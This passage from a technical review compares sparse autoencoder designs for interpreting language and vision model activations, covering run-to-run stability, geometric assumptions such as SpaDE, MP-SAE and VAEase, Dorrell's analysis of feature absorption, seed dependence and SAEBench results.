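| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

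On the synthetic data, iSAE-ME was almost perfectly stable. The encoder was clearly the bottleneck for AbsTopK. The overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914 when codes were computed from the same AbsTopK dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower method that adds one atom at a time and refits all the values after each addition. The poor result for plain TopK is less informative, because the true features could take negative values and TopK had only one non-negative latent for each feature.

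The overlap score could help little on these data because the AbsTopK dictionaries already scored 0.106, close to the 79/768 (0.103) expected for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. On a second synthetic dataset, with clustered features, adding the overlap score to the loss reduced the score from 0.229 to 0.095 and raised code overlap from 0.393 to 0.497.

The results on Pythia were very different. iSAE-ME again had the lowest error, but its code overlap was the lowest of the four, at 0.375. AbsTopK had the most stable dictionary and codes. Adding the overlap score lowered that score from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value for random directions, but it also reduced stability. Of the three changes, only signed latents, which Zhu and colleagues had already proposed, improved code overlap on Pythia.

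The TopK result supports measuring codes. Its dictionary similarity of 0.813 is close to the 0.82 that Song and colleagues found with a larger dictionary on another layer of the same model. But its code overlap of 0.398 means that two runs shared only about 23 of their 40 active latents on an input. Two AbsTopK runs shared about 31.

The ranking depends partly on how codes are compared. Nelson and colleagues also measured the length of the difference between two matched codes, relative to the average length of a code. By this measure, iSAE-ME was more stable than TopK on Pythia (0.297 against 0.492). The latents on which iSAE-ME's runs disagreed probably had small values. AbsTopK was still the most stable, at 0.212.

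In the same test on DINOv2, an image model, adding the overlap score raised code overlap from 0.524 to 0.585, while the multistep encoder lowered it to 0.356. TopK scored 0.519. On the other real model, adding the overlap score had lowered code overlap, as the multistep encoder did on both models.

Nelson and colleagues attribute the poor stability of iSAE-ME on real activations to optimisation. They argue that its encoder can represent good codes, but training doesn't reliably find the same ones. Another possible explanation is that some of the agreement between runs of ordinary SAEs comes from the limits of their simple encoders. On Pythia, orthogonal matching pursuit gave less stable codes than the SAEs' own encoders for all four designs. With the AbsTopK dictionaries, the overlap fell from 0.631 to 0.398. A method that searches more thoroughly for an accurate code may be more sensitive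 to small differences between dictionaries, while two simple encoders produce similar rough approximations.

Better codes during training may still improve agreement between runs. Choi and colleagues removed the encoder entirely and optimised the code of every input before each update of the dictionary. On activations from two vision models and two language models, dictionary agreement was 17.6% higher than the average for six SAE designs, and code agreement was 35.9% higher. Their method also penalises similar atoms that are active together and corrects the shrinkage caused by L1, so these results don't show that removing the encoder alone caused the gain.

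### Stability and performance on practical tasks

Nelson and colleagues also ran their Pythia SAEs through four tests from SAEBench. Two of these, sparse probing and prediction loss with SAE reconstructions, were described earlier. Spurious correlation removal tests whether switching off latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off a concept's latents affects the classifier for that concept without affecting classifiers for other concepts.

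| Test | TopK | AbsTopK | iSAE | iSAE-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss (lower is better) | 3.974 | 4.004 | 4.003 | 3.906 |
| Sparse probing | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.381 | 0.330 | 0.348 | 0.293 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.044 |

The scores don't follow the stability ranking. AbsTopK, the most stable design, came last on three tests and third on the other. iSAE-ME had the lowest code overlap but the best results on prediction loss and targeted probe perturbation. Many of the differences are too small to mean much, particularly in sparse probing, and SAEBench scores vary between runs. Spurious correlation removal may also favour TopK, because setting a latent to zero has a clearer meaning when its values can't be negative.

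These results count against ranking designs by stability alone. They are less of a problem for Nelson and colleagues, who describe identifiability as a "bare minimum" requirement for certain applications. On that reading, an SAE should first reach an acceptable level of agreement between runs, and other measures should decide among those that do. Neither they nor Song and colleagues say what that level should be.

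## The view that a design's assumptions should match the shape of the data

If a design can't isolate a certain kind of concept, every training run will miss it, even when the runs learn closely matching dictionaries. Agreement between runs therefore can't reveal this limitation. For this reason, some researchers argue that the choice of design should depend on how the model's concepts are arranged in activation space, because each encoder and penalty can find only concepts arranged in certain ways.

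In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) develop this view for the encoder. They compare it to a known result about disentanglement, the attempt to recover the separate factors that generated a dataset. The result is that no method can guarantee recovery unless its built-in assumptions match the data.

### The encoder as a projection

Hindupur and colleagues describe an SAE as two nested optimisation problems. The outer problem is ordinary dictionary learning with a sparsity penalty $R$. The inner problem restricts the codes. The encoder computes the pre-activations $v$ and returns the nearest point in a set $\mathcal{S}$ that depends on the design:

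$$\min \sum_x \lVert x - D\,z(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z(x)), \qquad z(x) = \arg\min_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} \lVert \pi - v(x) \rVert^2.$$

For ReLU, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every vector without negative entries. TopK also requires that at most $k$ entries are non-zero. In the earlier four-latent example, projecting to the nearest point in the ReLU set changes only the negative pre-activation, which becomes zero, while projecting to the nearest point in the TopK set with $k = 1$ keeps only the largest. JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with a second projection that switches each latent on or off.

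The set $\mathcal{S}$ shapes each latent's receptive field, the set of inputs that activate it. A latent isolates a concept only if its receptive field contains the concept's inputs and no others.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, a receptive field is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. These designs therefore assume that a flat boundary separates each concept from all the rest. They have trouble with concepts that differ in magnitude. If three concepts share a direction but have lengths 1, 2 and 3, no half-space contains only the middle one. Researchers have found such features, called onion features, in recurrent networks trained to copy sequences.

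With TopK, whether a latent is active depends on how its pre-activation ranks against the others. Without offsets, doubling an input doubles every pre-activation and leaves their ranking unchanged, so a latent's receptive field depends only on the input's direction. In the four-latent example with $k = 1$, latent 3 is active for inputs at angles between about 27° and 72°, whatever their length. In more dimensions, the receptive fields are made up of pyramids with their tips at the origin. TopK thus assumes that concepts lie at different angles.

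TopK also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents, but evidence from language models suggests that the number varies. The truth of a statement seems to correspond to one direction, while the days of the week lie on a circle, which takes up two dimensions. This second limitation comes from the fixed $k$, so it applies less to BatchTopK, which Hindupur and colleagues did not test.

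*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the work, goes too far in claiming that a latent will never activate for a concept outside these bounds. A ReLU latent can activate for the concept of length 2, but it will also activate for a neighbouring concept. Two latents can identify the concept together if one is active above length 1.5 and the other above 2.5. The framework limits what a single latent can isolate, which matters because researchers usually interpret latents one at a time.

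### An encoder based on distance

To show how knowledge of the data could guide a design, Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space, and the encoder measures how far the input is from every prototype:

$$z = \text{Sparsemax}\big(-\eta\,\lVert x - w_1 \rVert^2, \dots, -\eta\,\lVert x - w_M \rVert^2\big).$$

Sparsemax returns the vector nearest to its input among those whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1, and $\eta$ controls how sparse the result is. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the prototypes are $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$. The activation $(1.2, 0)$ has squared distances of 0.04 and 3.24 from the prototypes, so its code is $(1, 0)$. The activation $(1.9, 0)$ has squared distances of 0.81 and 1.21, so its code is $(0.7, 0.3)$. SpaDE can therefore separate concepts by length, and the number of active latents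 can vary between inputs. SpaDE's penalty multiplies each latent's value by the squared distance between the input and the prototype, which draws active prototypes toward the data.

Requiring latent values to sum to 1 restricts what an autoencoder can reconstruct. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions, whose reconstructions fill a cone because each active atom can contribute any positive amount, from methods that treat concepts as points. In the second group, each reconstruction is a weighted average of the atoms, so it has to lie in the bounded shape between them.

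SpaDE represents concepts as points. With atoms at $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, it can represent either of two concepts or neither, but it can't reconstruct $(1, 1)$, where both are present. It would need longer atoms or a separate atom for the combination. This limitation makes SpaDE a poor fit for the superposition hypothesis, in which an activation is the sum of several concepts.

### Tests on clusters and real activations

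Hindupur and colleagues compared SpaDE with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. They scored latents by F1, which combines the share of a latent's activations that belong to a concept with the share of the concept's inputs that activate the latent. A score of 1 means the latent activates on every input with that concept and on no others.

The first dataset had six equally large clusters in a plane, each representing a concept. They were 60° apart, with centres alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The outer three formed a triangle around the inner three, so no straight line could separate an inner cluster from all three outer ones. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. SpaDE reached 1 on both.

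The half-space limit explains only part of that failure. A half-plane that contains one inner and one outer cluster would score about 0.67, so the trained latents did worse than that limit alone would cause. It is also unclear why TopK's latents did only moderately well on both types of cluster, since the clusters all lie at different angles, as TopK assumes. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that quality varied between its latents, since the best one captured the outer cluster well.

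The test of dimensionality used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions but had similar total variance. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other three designs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters, and with one setting the number of latents SpaDE used matched the true dimensions almost exactly.

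They also trained SAEs on two real networks:

- **A small transformer trained on an artificial grammar.** The concepts were parts of speech. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower and did best at a different sparsity for each part of speech. To reach 5% error, TopK needed a different $k$ for each one.
- **DINOv2, an image model.** The SAEs had 200 latents, and the concepts were ten classes of image. SpaDE had the highest scores across the classes and reached 1 on four of them, including the tench (a fish) and the French horn.

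All these concepts are mutually exclusive, and most form clusters. Such data suit an encoder like SpaDE's, which measures distance to prototypes, so the results are better evidence that a design should fit its data than that SpaDE suits language models. Hindupur and colleagues claim only the former. They present SpaDE as an example of the method, and acknowledge that its latents can become too specialised and that overlapping concepts might behave differently.

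### What the L1 loss allows

The training loss also favours some arrangements of concepts over others. Dorrell (2026) studies the loss separately in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* by removing the encoder and giving each input the best possible code. The loss is squared error plus an L1 penalty, with non-negative codes and atoms of length one. He then asks what must be true of any dictionary that no small change can improve.

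A case with two latents shows how the argument works. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be their atoms, $\theta$ the angle between them, and $m_2$ the average value of latent 2. Add a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of latent 2's value to latent 1's, and replace $w_2$ with $w_2 - \varepsilon w_1$ to compensate. The reconstruction doesn't change, but the penalty does:

- Latent 1's average value rises by $\varepsilon m_2$.
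- The new second atom has a length of about $1 - \varepsilon\cos\theta$. Restoring it to length one lowers latent 2's average by $\varepsilon m_2 \cos\theta$.

The rise is at least as large as the fall, so the change doesn't pay if the two latents are sometimes off together. But suppose that latent 2 never falls below some value $c$ while latent 1 is off. Latent 1 is then at least $\varepsilon c$ on every input, and the decoder's offset can supply that constant without any penalty. The change now lowers the loss if

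$$\cos\theta > 1 - \frac{c}{m_2}.$$

If $c$ is half of latent 2's average, atoms less than 60° apart are unstable. Dorrell's explanation is that similar atoms account for similar parts of the data, and if they are never off together, merging them does little harm.

The general condition covers every latent at once. For each latent $d$, take all the inputs on which it is off and divide every latent's value by that latent's average. Subtract 1, so that −1 means off and 0 means average. Each input gives a point, and the convex hull of these points is the set of all their weighted averages. In an optimal dictionary,

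$$-(\cos\theta_{d1}, \dots, \cos\theta_{dM}) \in \text{conv}\Big\{\Big(\frac{z_1}{m_1} - 1, \dots, \frac{z_M}{m_M} - 1\Big) : z_d = 0\Big\}.$$

With two latents, the hull is the interval between latent 2's lowest and highest normalised values when latent 1 is off. For independent, sparse features, this interval covers at least −1 to 1, so it contains every possible cosine and the features are stable at any angle. In the example with $c = m_2/2$, the interval starts at −0.5, which again gives the 60° limit.

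### Why hierarchies split

The condition fails for nearly every hierarchy. If latent 1 represents dogs and latent 2 represents poodles, latent 2 is always off when latent 1 is off. The interval shrinks to the single point −1, so the condition holds only if the two atoms are identical.

Training instead moves in the opposite direction to the earlier change. Each step subtracts a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poodle latent's value from the dog latent's and adds $\varepsilon w_1$ to the poodle atom. The dog latent stays non-negative because it is active on every poodle. Its average falls by $\varepsilon m_2$, while the poodle latent's average rises by only $\varepsilon m_2\cos\theta$, so the penalty falls whenever the atoms differ. Repeating the step switches the dog latent off on poodles and adds the dog direction to the poodle atom, which is feature absorption.

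Feature splitting has the same cause. An SAE with enough latents can give each dog breed its own latent and drop the general dog latent. The breed latents are then mutually exclusive. Dorrell proves that this arrangement is stable for perpendicular atoms if some inputs contain none of the categories, and for atoms at any angles if at least half of the inputs contain none. Absorption is a version of splitting in which the SAE keeps the general latent, but only for dogs that have no breed latent.

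Latents often split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, as Bricken and colleagues found with a latent for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as characters). The results above imply that the L1 loss would produce this split even if the language model had a general feature for base64, so the split does not show that the model lacks one.

The same reasoning applies to features missing from the dictionary. If an SAE has a latent for dogs but none for poodles, the dog atom must absorb part of the poodle direction, even if the two are perpendicular. A latent's atom can exclude features that vary widely while the latent is off, and a larger $\lambda$ loosens the constraint. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found similar mixing when L0 was too low, though in SAEs with a different kind of sparsity constraint.

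### Opposite pairs and ever finer features

Dorrell also explains a pattern that Sun and colleagues reported in SAEs trained on Gemma 2. Some latents were active on 10% to 50% of inputs and came in pairs with opposite atoms. The pairs disappeared when the design allowed negative values.

He solves the case where the data vary along a single line. If $\lambda$ is small, the reconstruction is nearly exact, so the L1 penalty is the average distance between the data and the decoder's offset, which is smallest when the offset is the median. If a variable is at its lowest value on more than half of the inputs, the median is that value, and one latent can represent everything above it. Otherwise there are data on both sides of the median, and a non-negative code needs one latent for each side. Neither latent can be active on more than half of the inputs, which matches the 50% ceiling in Gemma. The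 two latents represent one variable, so counting them as two concepts would be a mistake.

In more dimensions, the offset moves to the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. Whenever two latents are active on an input, a single atom pointing from the offset to that input can reconstruct it just as well with a lower L1 penalty. With enough latents, splitting can therefore continue until an optimal dictionary has one atom for every direction in which data lie. Dorrell tested this with 30 latents on data shaped like a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm.

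Activations within a distance $\lambda$ of the offset need no latent. More generally, once every reconstruction error has length at most $\lambda$, an extra latent can't improve a dictionary that satisfies the earlier conditions. But language-model activations lie in very many directions, so in practice larger SAEs will keep learning narrower features. Splitting won't stop at a natural set of concepts unless the data lie along a few lines, as in the cross.

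### Trained SAEs on familiar and unfamiliar data

Trained SAEs are not exact optima, so Dorrell checked whether they meet his conditions. He used an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, trained with an L1 penalty on a collection of web pages. He found no violations among the 3,700 latents that were active often enough to test, which form about 14 million ordered pairs. Random sets of up to 100 latents also met the conditions.

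He then applied the same SAE to other data. Violations increased with distance from layer 8. English Wikipedia produced no pairwise violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. Most of these involved new hierarchies. For example, a latent that responds to French loanwords in English text was active so widely on French text that it accompanied every activation of a latent for words like "as". The pair had satisfied the condition on the training data, where each could be active without the other.

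Researchers could therefore use the test, without labels, to detect when a dictionary doesn't suit new data. Passing is much weaker evidence that the latents are correct, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. Even an optimal dictionary can contain absorbed features, which pass because they are mutually exclusive. Dorrell's theory also leaves out the encoder and covers only the L1 penalty, so it doesn't directly apply to TopK.

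### An encoder for hierarchies

If hierarchies are common in language models, one response is to design an SAE for them. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) starts from evidence that general and specific concepts have perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level can overlap. The paper calls this arrangement conditional orthogonality.

Their design, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit, the one-atom-at-a-time method mentioned earlier, as its encoder. Suppose the atoms are $(1, 0, 0)$ for animals, $(0, 1, 0)$ for dogs and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ for cats, and the activation is $(2, 0.6, 0.8)$, which is twice the animal atom plus the cat atom. An ordinary encoder whose rows equal the atoms gives pre-activations of 2, 0.6 and 1, so the dog latent becomes active unless a threshold or a limit of two latents excludes it. Matching pursuit first selects the animal atom, which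 leaves $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, and then the cat atom, which leaves zero, so the dog latent stays inactive.

Costa and colleagues tested MP-SAE on 20 synthetic concepts. Eleven were general, and three of those had three specific concepts each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels separate but gave related specific concepts a negative overlap that wasn't in the data. When the true overlap within a level was low to moderate, only MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the overlaps. At high overlap, it became less accurate on both.

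On activations from four image and image-text models, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other designs at similar sparsity. Its dictionary atoms overlapped more overall, but the atoms it used together on an input overlapped less. Users can also change the number of steps after training, because an extra step never increases the error. A TopK SAE can get worse when $k$ differs from the value used in training.

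On CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space, ordinary SAEs learned mostly latents that responded only to images or only to text. MP-SAE learned many that responded to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that MP-SAE's first steps remove what is specific to images or text, leaving the shared meaning.

Better reconstruction is weak support for MP-SAE, because matching pursuit SAEs also reconstructed best on *SynthSAEBench* but matched the true features poorly. That benchmark includes hierarchies, but its directions overlap by accident, so it may lack the perpendicular levels that MP-SAE assumes. A hierarchy alone is therefore not enough reason to favour matching pursuit. Costa and colleagues don't present MP-SAE as a superior design, and they expect it to fit poorly when concepts are flat, entangled or categorical.

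### Data on several low-dimensional surfaces

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, assume that the data lie on several manifolds, which are smooth shapes such as lines, planes or curved sheets. An SAE should then use as many latents on each input as that input's manifold has dimensions.

Their design, VAEase, is based on the variational autoencoder, or VAE. A VAE's encoder gives each latent a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from that distribution. The training loss turns unneeded latents into pure noise with $\sigma$ close to 1, while useful latents have $\sigma$ close to 0. To keep out the noise, the decoder learns zero weights for the unneeded latents, but this shuts them off for every input. VAEase instead multiplies each random value by $1 - \sigma$ before decoding:

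$$\tilde z = (1 - \sigma(x)) \odot z.$$

Noise becomes nearly zero and useful values pass almost unchanged, so different inputs can use different latents. Lu and colleagues prove that, as the decoder's noise approaches zero, the best solutions reconstruct the data exactly and use the correct number of latents on almost every input. The proof requires the number of latents to be at least the sum of the manifolds' dimensions.

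They tested the prediction on data with known dimensions by estimating how many latents each design used across a whole manifold.

| Manifold | True dimensions | VAEase | TopK | SAE with L1 | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, first | 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Flat, second | 4 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Flat, third | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Curved, first | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 17 |
| Curved, second | 5 | 5 | 12 | 26 | 21 |
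| Curved, third | 10 | 11 | 18 | 39 | 20 |
| Curved, fourth | 10 | 11 | 19 | 29 | 19 |

On the flat manifolds, TopK used at most four latents on any input, since $k = 4$. Its counts are higher because it used different latents in different parts of the same manifold. On activations from a small Pythia model, VAEase had the lowest error (39.5, against 45.1 for TopK) and the fewest active latents on average (22.5, against 30).

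The theorem determines how many latents are active but not what they represent. On a flat four-dimensional manifold, any four independent directions would give the right number. All concepts with several dimensions share this problem. Lu and colleagues did not try to interpret the latents they found in Pythia. With a nonlinear decoder, like the one they used for the curved manifolds, a latent no longer has a fixed atom to interpret.

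### When the shape is unknown

An obvious objection to this approach is that nobody knows how most concepts are arranged in a language model's activations. Hindupur and colleagues concede that a complete answer "remains elusive". The evidence covers a few cases, such as weekdays, truth and simple hierarchies, and different designs suit different cases. There may be no single design that suits a layer containing all of them.

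Which design suits the data can also depend on what counts as a concept. An SAE with non-negative codes can represent the circle of weekdays using a few atoms that span its plane, or seven atoms placed around the circle, one for each day. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the weekdays, and the activations alone don't determine whether the concept is the circle or the individual day.

Using an SAE to discover the geometry would be circular, because the SAE's design influences the result. Researchers who have labels can avoid this by measuring the geometry directly. In the grammar experiment, Hindupur and colleagues measured how many dimensions contained 99% of the variance for each part of speech, which required no SAE. Someone who wants to study dates could likewise measure their arrangement and choose a design to suit it. But researchers often use SAEs to look for concepts that nobody has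 labelled, and they can't measure the geometry of those concepts in advance.

Knowing a design's assumptions is useful even when the data's geometry is unknown, because it shows which patterns the design would produce anyway. Given Dorrell's analysis, neither a missing general latent nor a pair of opposite latents is good evidence about how a language model organises its concepts. The synthetic tests can also rule out a design for a particular purpose, such as a design with a small fixed $k$ for representing concepts known to have many dimensions. Choosing among the remaining designs would require evidence about the geometry of unlabelled concepts, which none of these studies provides.

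## The view that no decomposition is unique and usefulness should decide

Some researchers doubt that a layer's activations have a single correct division into concepts, or at least that SAEs can find it. For example, a dictionary can represent the days of the week as a circle or as seven separate concepts and rebuild the same activations either way. On this view, an SAE is one workable division of activation space, and the best design depends on the task. Someone who wants to remove a concept from a model may have good reason to choose a different SAE from someone who wants latents that are easy to describe.

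This view can be a claim about language models (they have no single correct set of features) or a more cautious claim about SAEs (they don't find such a set, even if one exists). Most of the evidence concerns the claim about SAEs.

### How much two training runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much a dictionary depends on the random seed. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed.

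They matched the latents twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder rows and once by atoms. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of latents passed. Most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly unrelated, and matching each latent to its nearest neighbour gave almost the same percentage. A blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, gives about 53% for a similar comparison, so the exact figure seems to depend on the set-up.

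Song and colleagues' average similarity of 0.82 for TopK on the same model is not directly comparable, though it seems more reassuring, because an average includes pairs with a similarity of 0.6, which are not counted under the 0.7 rule. They also compared only atoms, in SAEs half the size.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. The percentage fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that continues to zero. Some latents might therefore stay unmatched however many SAEs one trains, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

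Many of the unshared latents seem to be interpretable, so researchers can't ignore them all as noise. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which passages activate it. The average accuracy was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Latents that appeared in more SAEs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in other languages.

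A good description of a latent doesn't prove that the latent matters to the model. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, warn that an SAE can have high average automated interpretability scores without recovering features that the model learned.

The fraction of shared latents fell as the SAEs became wider or used more active latents, and it rose with longer training. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, the reverse of what Song and colleagues found.

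Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should look for "useful ways of cutting up the activation space" instead of a universal set of features. They attribute the differences between training runs to the many local minima of the training loss. But a single correct set of features could still exist. Training might often miss it, or, as noted earlier, each run might learn a different subset of it.

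The effect of width seems to count against this last explanation, because a wider SAE has room for more of the true features and so should agree better with another of the same size. However, the extra latents may represent rare features, and there are many more of those to choose from. The study is therefore strong evidence against treating one SAE as a full inventory of a model's features, but it doesn't settle whether such an inventory exists.

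Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose warn that two of these SAEs may therefore agree more closely than two independent runs would. They think this probably affected a study that matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

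### What changes with dictionary size

The number of latents also affects which features an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature can be divided into simpler ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

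They tested completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing information that the latent captures. If the error rises, the combined SAE probably represents the same content twice. Their main experiments used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents.

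Leask and colleagues call a latent novel if its similarity to every atom in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. Adding novel latents tended to lower the error. Adding more similar latents tended to raise it, so these had to replace their counterparts instead. By adding novel latents and swapping groups of similar ones, the researchers turned the smallest SAE into one with 12,288 latents, passing through three intermediate sizes. Both kinds of change lowered the error on average. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, because some of their error came from missing features and not just from imprecise versions of the features they had.

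A larger dictionary has a different problem, because it has room for latents that combine features, so that fewer latents need to be active at once. It might learn a "blue square" latent instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square", even if the model represents colour and shape independently.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the atoms of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. It split the atom for Albert Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini chose the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size as the meta-SAE.

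The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, so the rest of the Einstein atom could be specific to Einstein. Absorption could also add a "scientist" component to the Einstein atom even if the model had a separate, indivisible feature for Einstein. The experiment shows that many atoms of large SAEs are divisible, but it is weaker evidence that the model's own features are.

These results and the seed study cast doubt on all three properties. A new seed changes the dictionary, a small dictionary lacks features, and a large one contains combinations of features. Making the dictionary larger adds missing features but also encourages more combinations, so Leask and colleagues doubt that any one size is both complete and atomic. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* recommends trying several sizes for each task but offers no method for choosing among them.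 Leask and colleagues are also unsure whether canonical units exist.

### What SAEBench measures

Choosing a design by its usefulness requires tests of usefulness. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled eight measures in *SAEBench* and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts the next token from SAE reconstructions |
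| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a latent's description to predict when it activates |
| Sparse probing | How well one latent, or a few, can predict a labelled concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent for a word's first letter stays off on some words because other latents take over |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering related facts |
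| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes biology knowledge but preserves other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off a concept's latents affects only that concept's classifier |

A RAVEL test might try to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still giving its language as French. The test copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and scores both whether the country changes and whether the language stays the same. An SAE that uses the same latents for country and language would score badly.

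Loss recovered is the measure closest to the usual reconstruction score. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ its loss with SAE reconstructions, and $H_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activations, the score is

$$\frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}.$$

If the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.35 with the SAE's reconstructions and 10 with the activations set to zero, the loss-recovered score is 0.95. Zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that an SAE can score well while making the model noticeably worse.

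The main comparison used SAEs with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. When L0 was below 100, BatchTopK had the best trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-Anneal and ReLU. Matryoshka ranked fifth, but at L0 values between 40 and 200 it did best on five of the eight measures: feature absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

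The rankings of other designs also depended on the metric. P-Anneal had less absorption than Gated SAEs but recovered less of the loss. ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstructions, yet with an L0 above 200 they were the best at predicting a concept from a single latent. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that measuring the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity is necessary but not sufficient for evaluating SAEs. A design that improves this trade-off may do no better on practical tasks.

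Dictionary size had mixed effects as well. Larger dictionaries generally recovered more of the loss and had latents that were easier to describe, but in most designs they had more absorption and did worse at removing spurious correlations. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved at removing these correlations as they grew, and their absorption increased only slightly. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the other designs split general concepts across too many latents, which Matryoshka's nested dictionaries help to prevent.

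The best L0 also depended on the task. Low values often made latents easier to interpret, while high values reduced absorption and improved reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation. Intermediate values sometimes did best on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. This range is below Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate for the same layer, which came from smaller SAEs. An L0 that works reasonably well across these tasks may therefore still be low enough to mix correlated features.

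Results on one language model may not apply to another. Matryoshka's advantage at removing spurious correlations did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts poorly.

### SAEs against simpler methods

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with each other, but a user can also choose a method that doesn't use an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such methods do better on several of the benchmark's tasks.

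In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for probing, which means training a small classifier to detect a concept in a model's activations. They used 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or happy messages. For each SAE probe, they picked the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

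"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tested whether SAE probes help a practitioner who already has other probing methods. For each dataset, it selected the best method on validation data and measured that method's accuracy on test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. When training data was plentiful and balanced, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. They also brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce, one class was much more common or some labels were wrong.

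SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99 (guessing gives 0.5). Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

The choice of SAE design made little difference to probing results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight versions released between October 2023 and December 2024, and the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. They also note that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a classifier only a small advantage, so poor probing results don't prove that the features are wrong.

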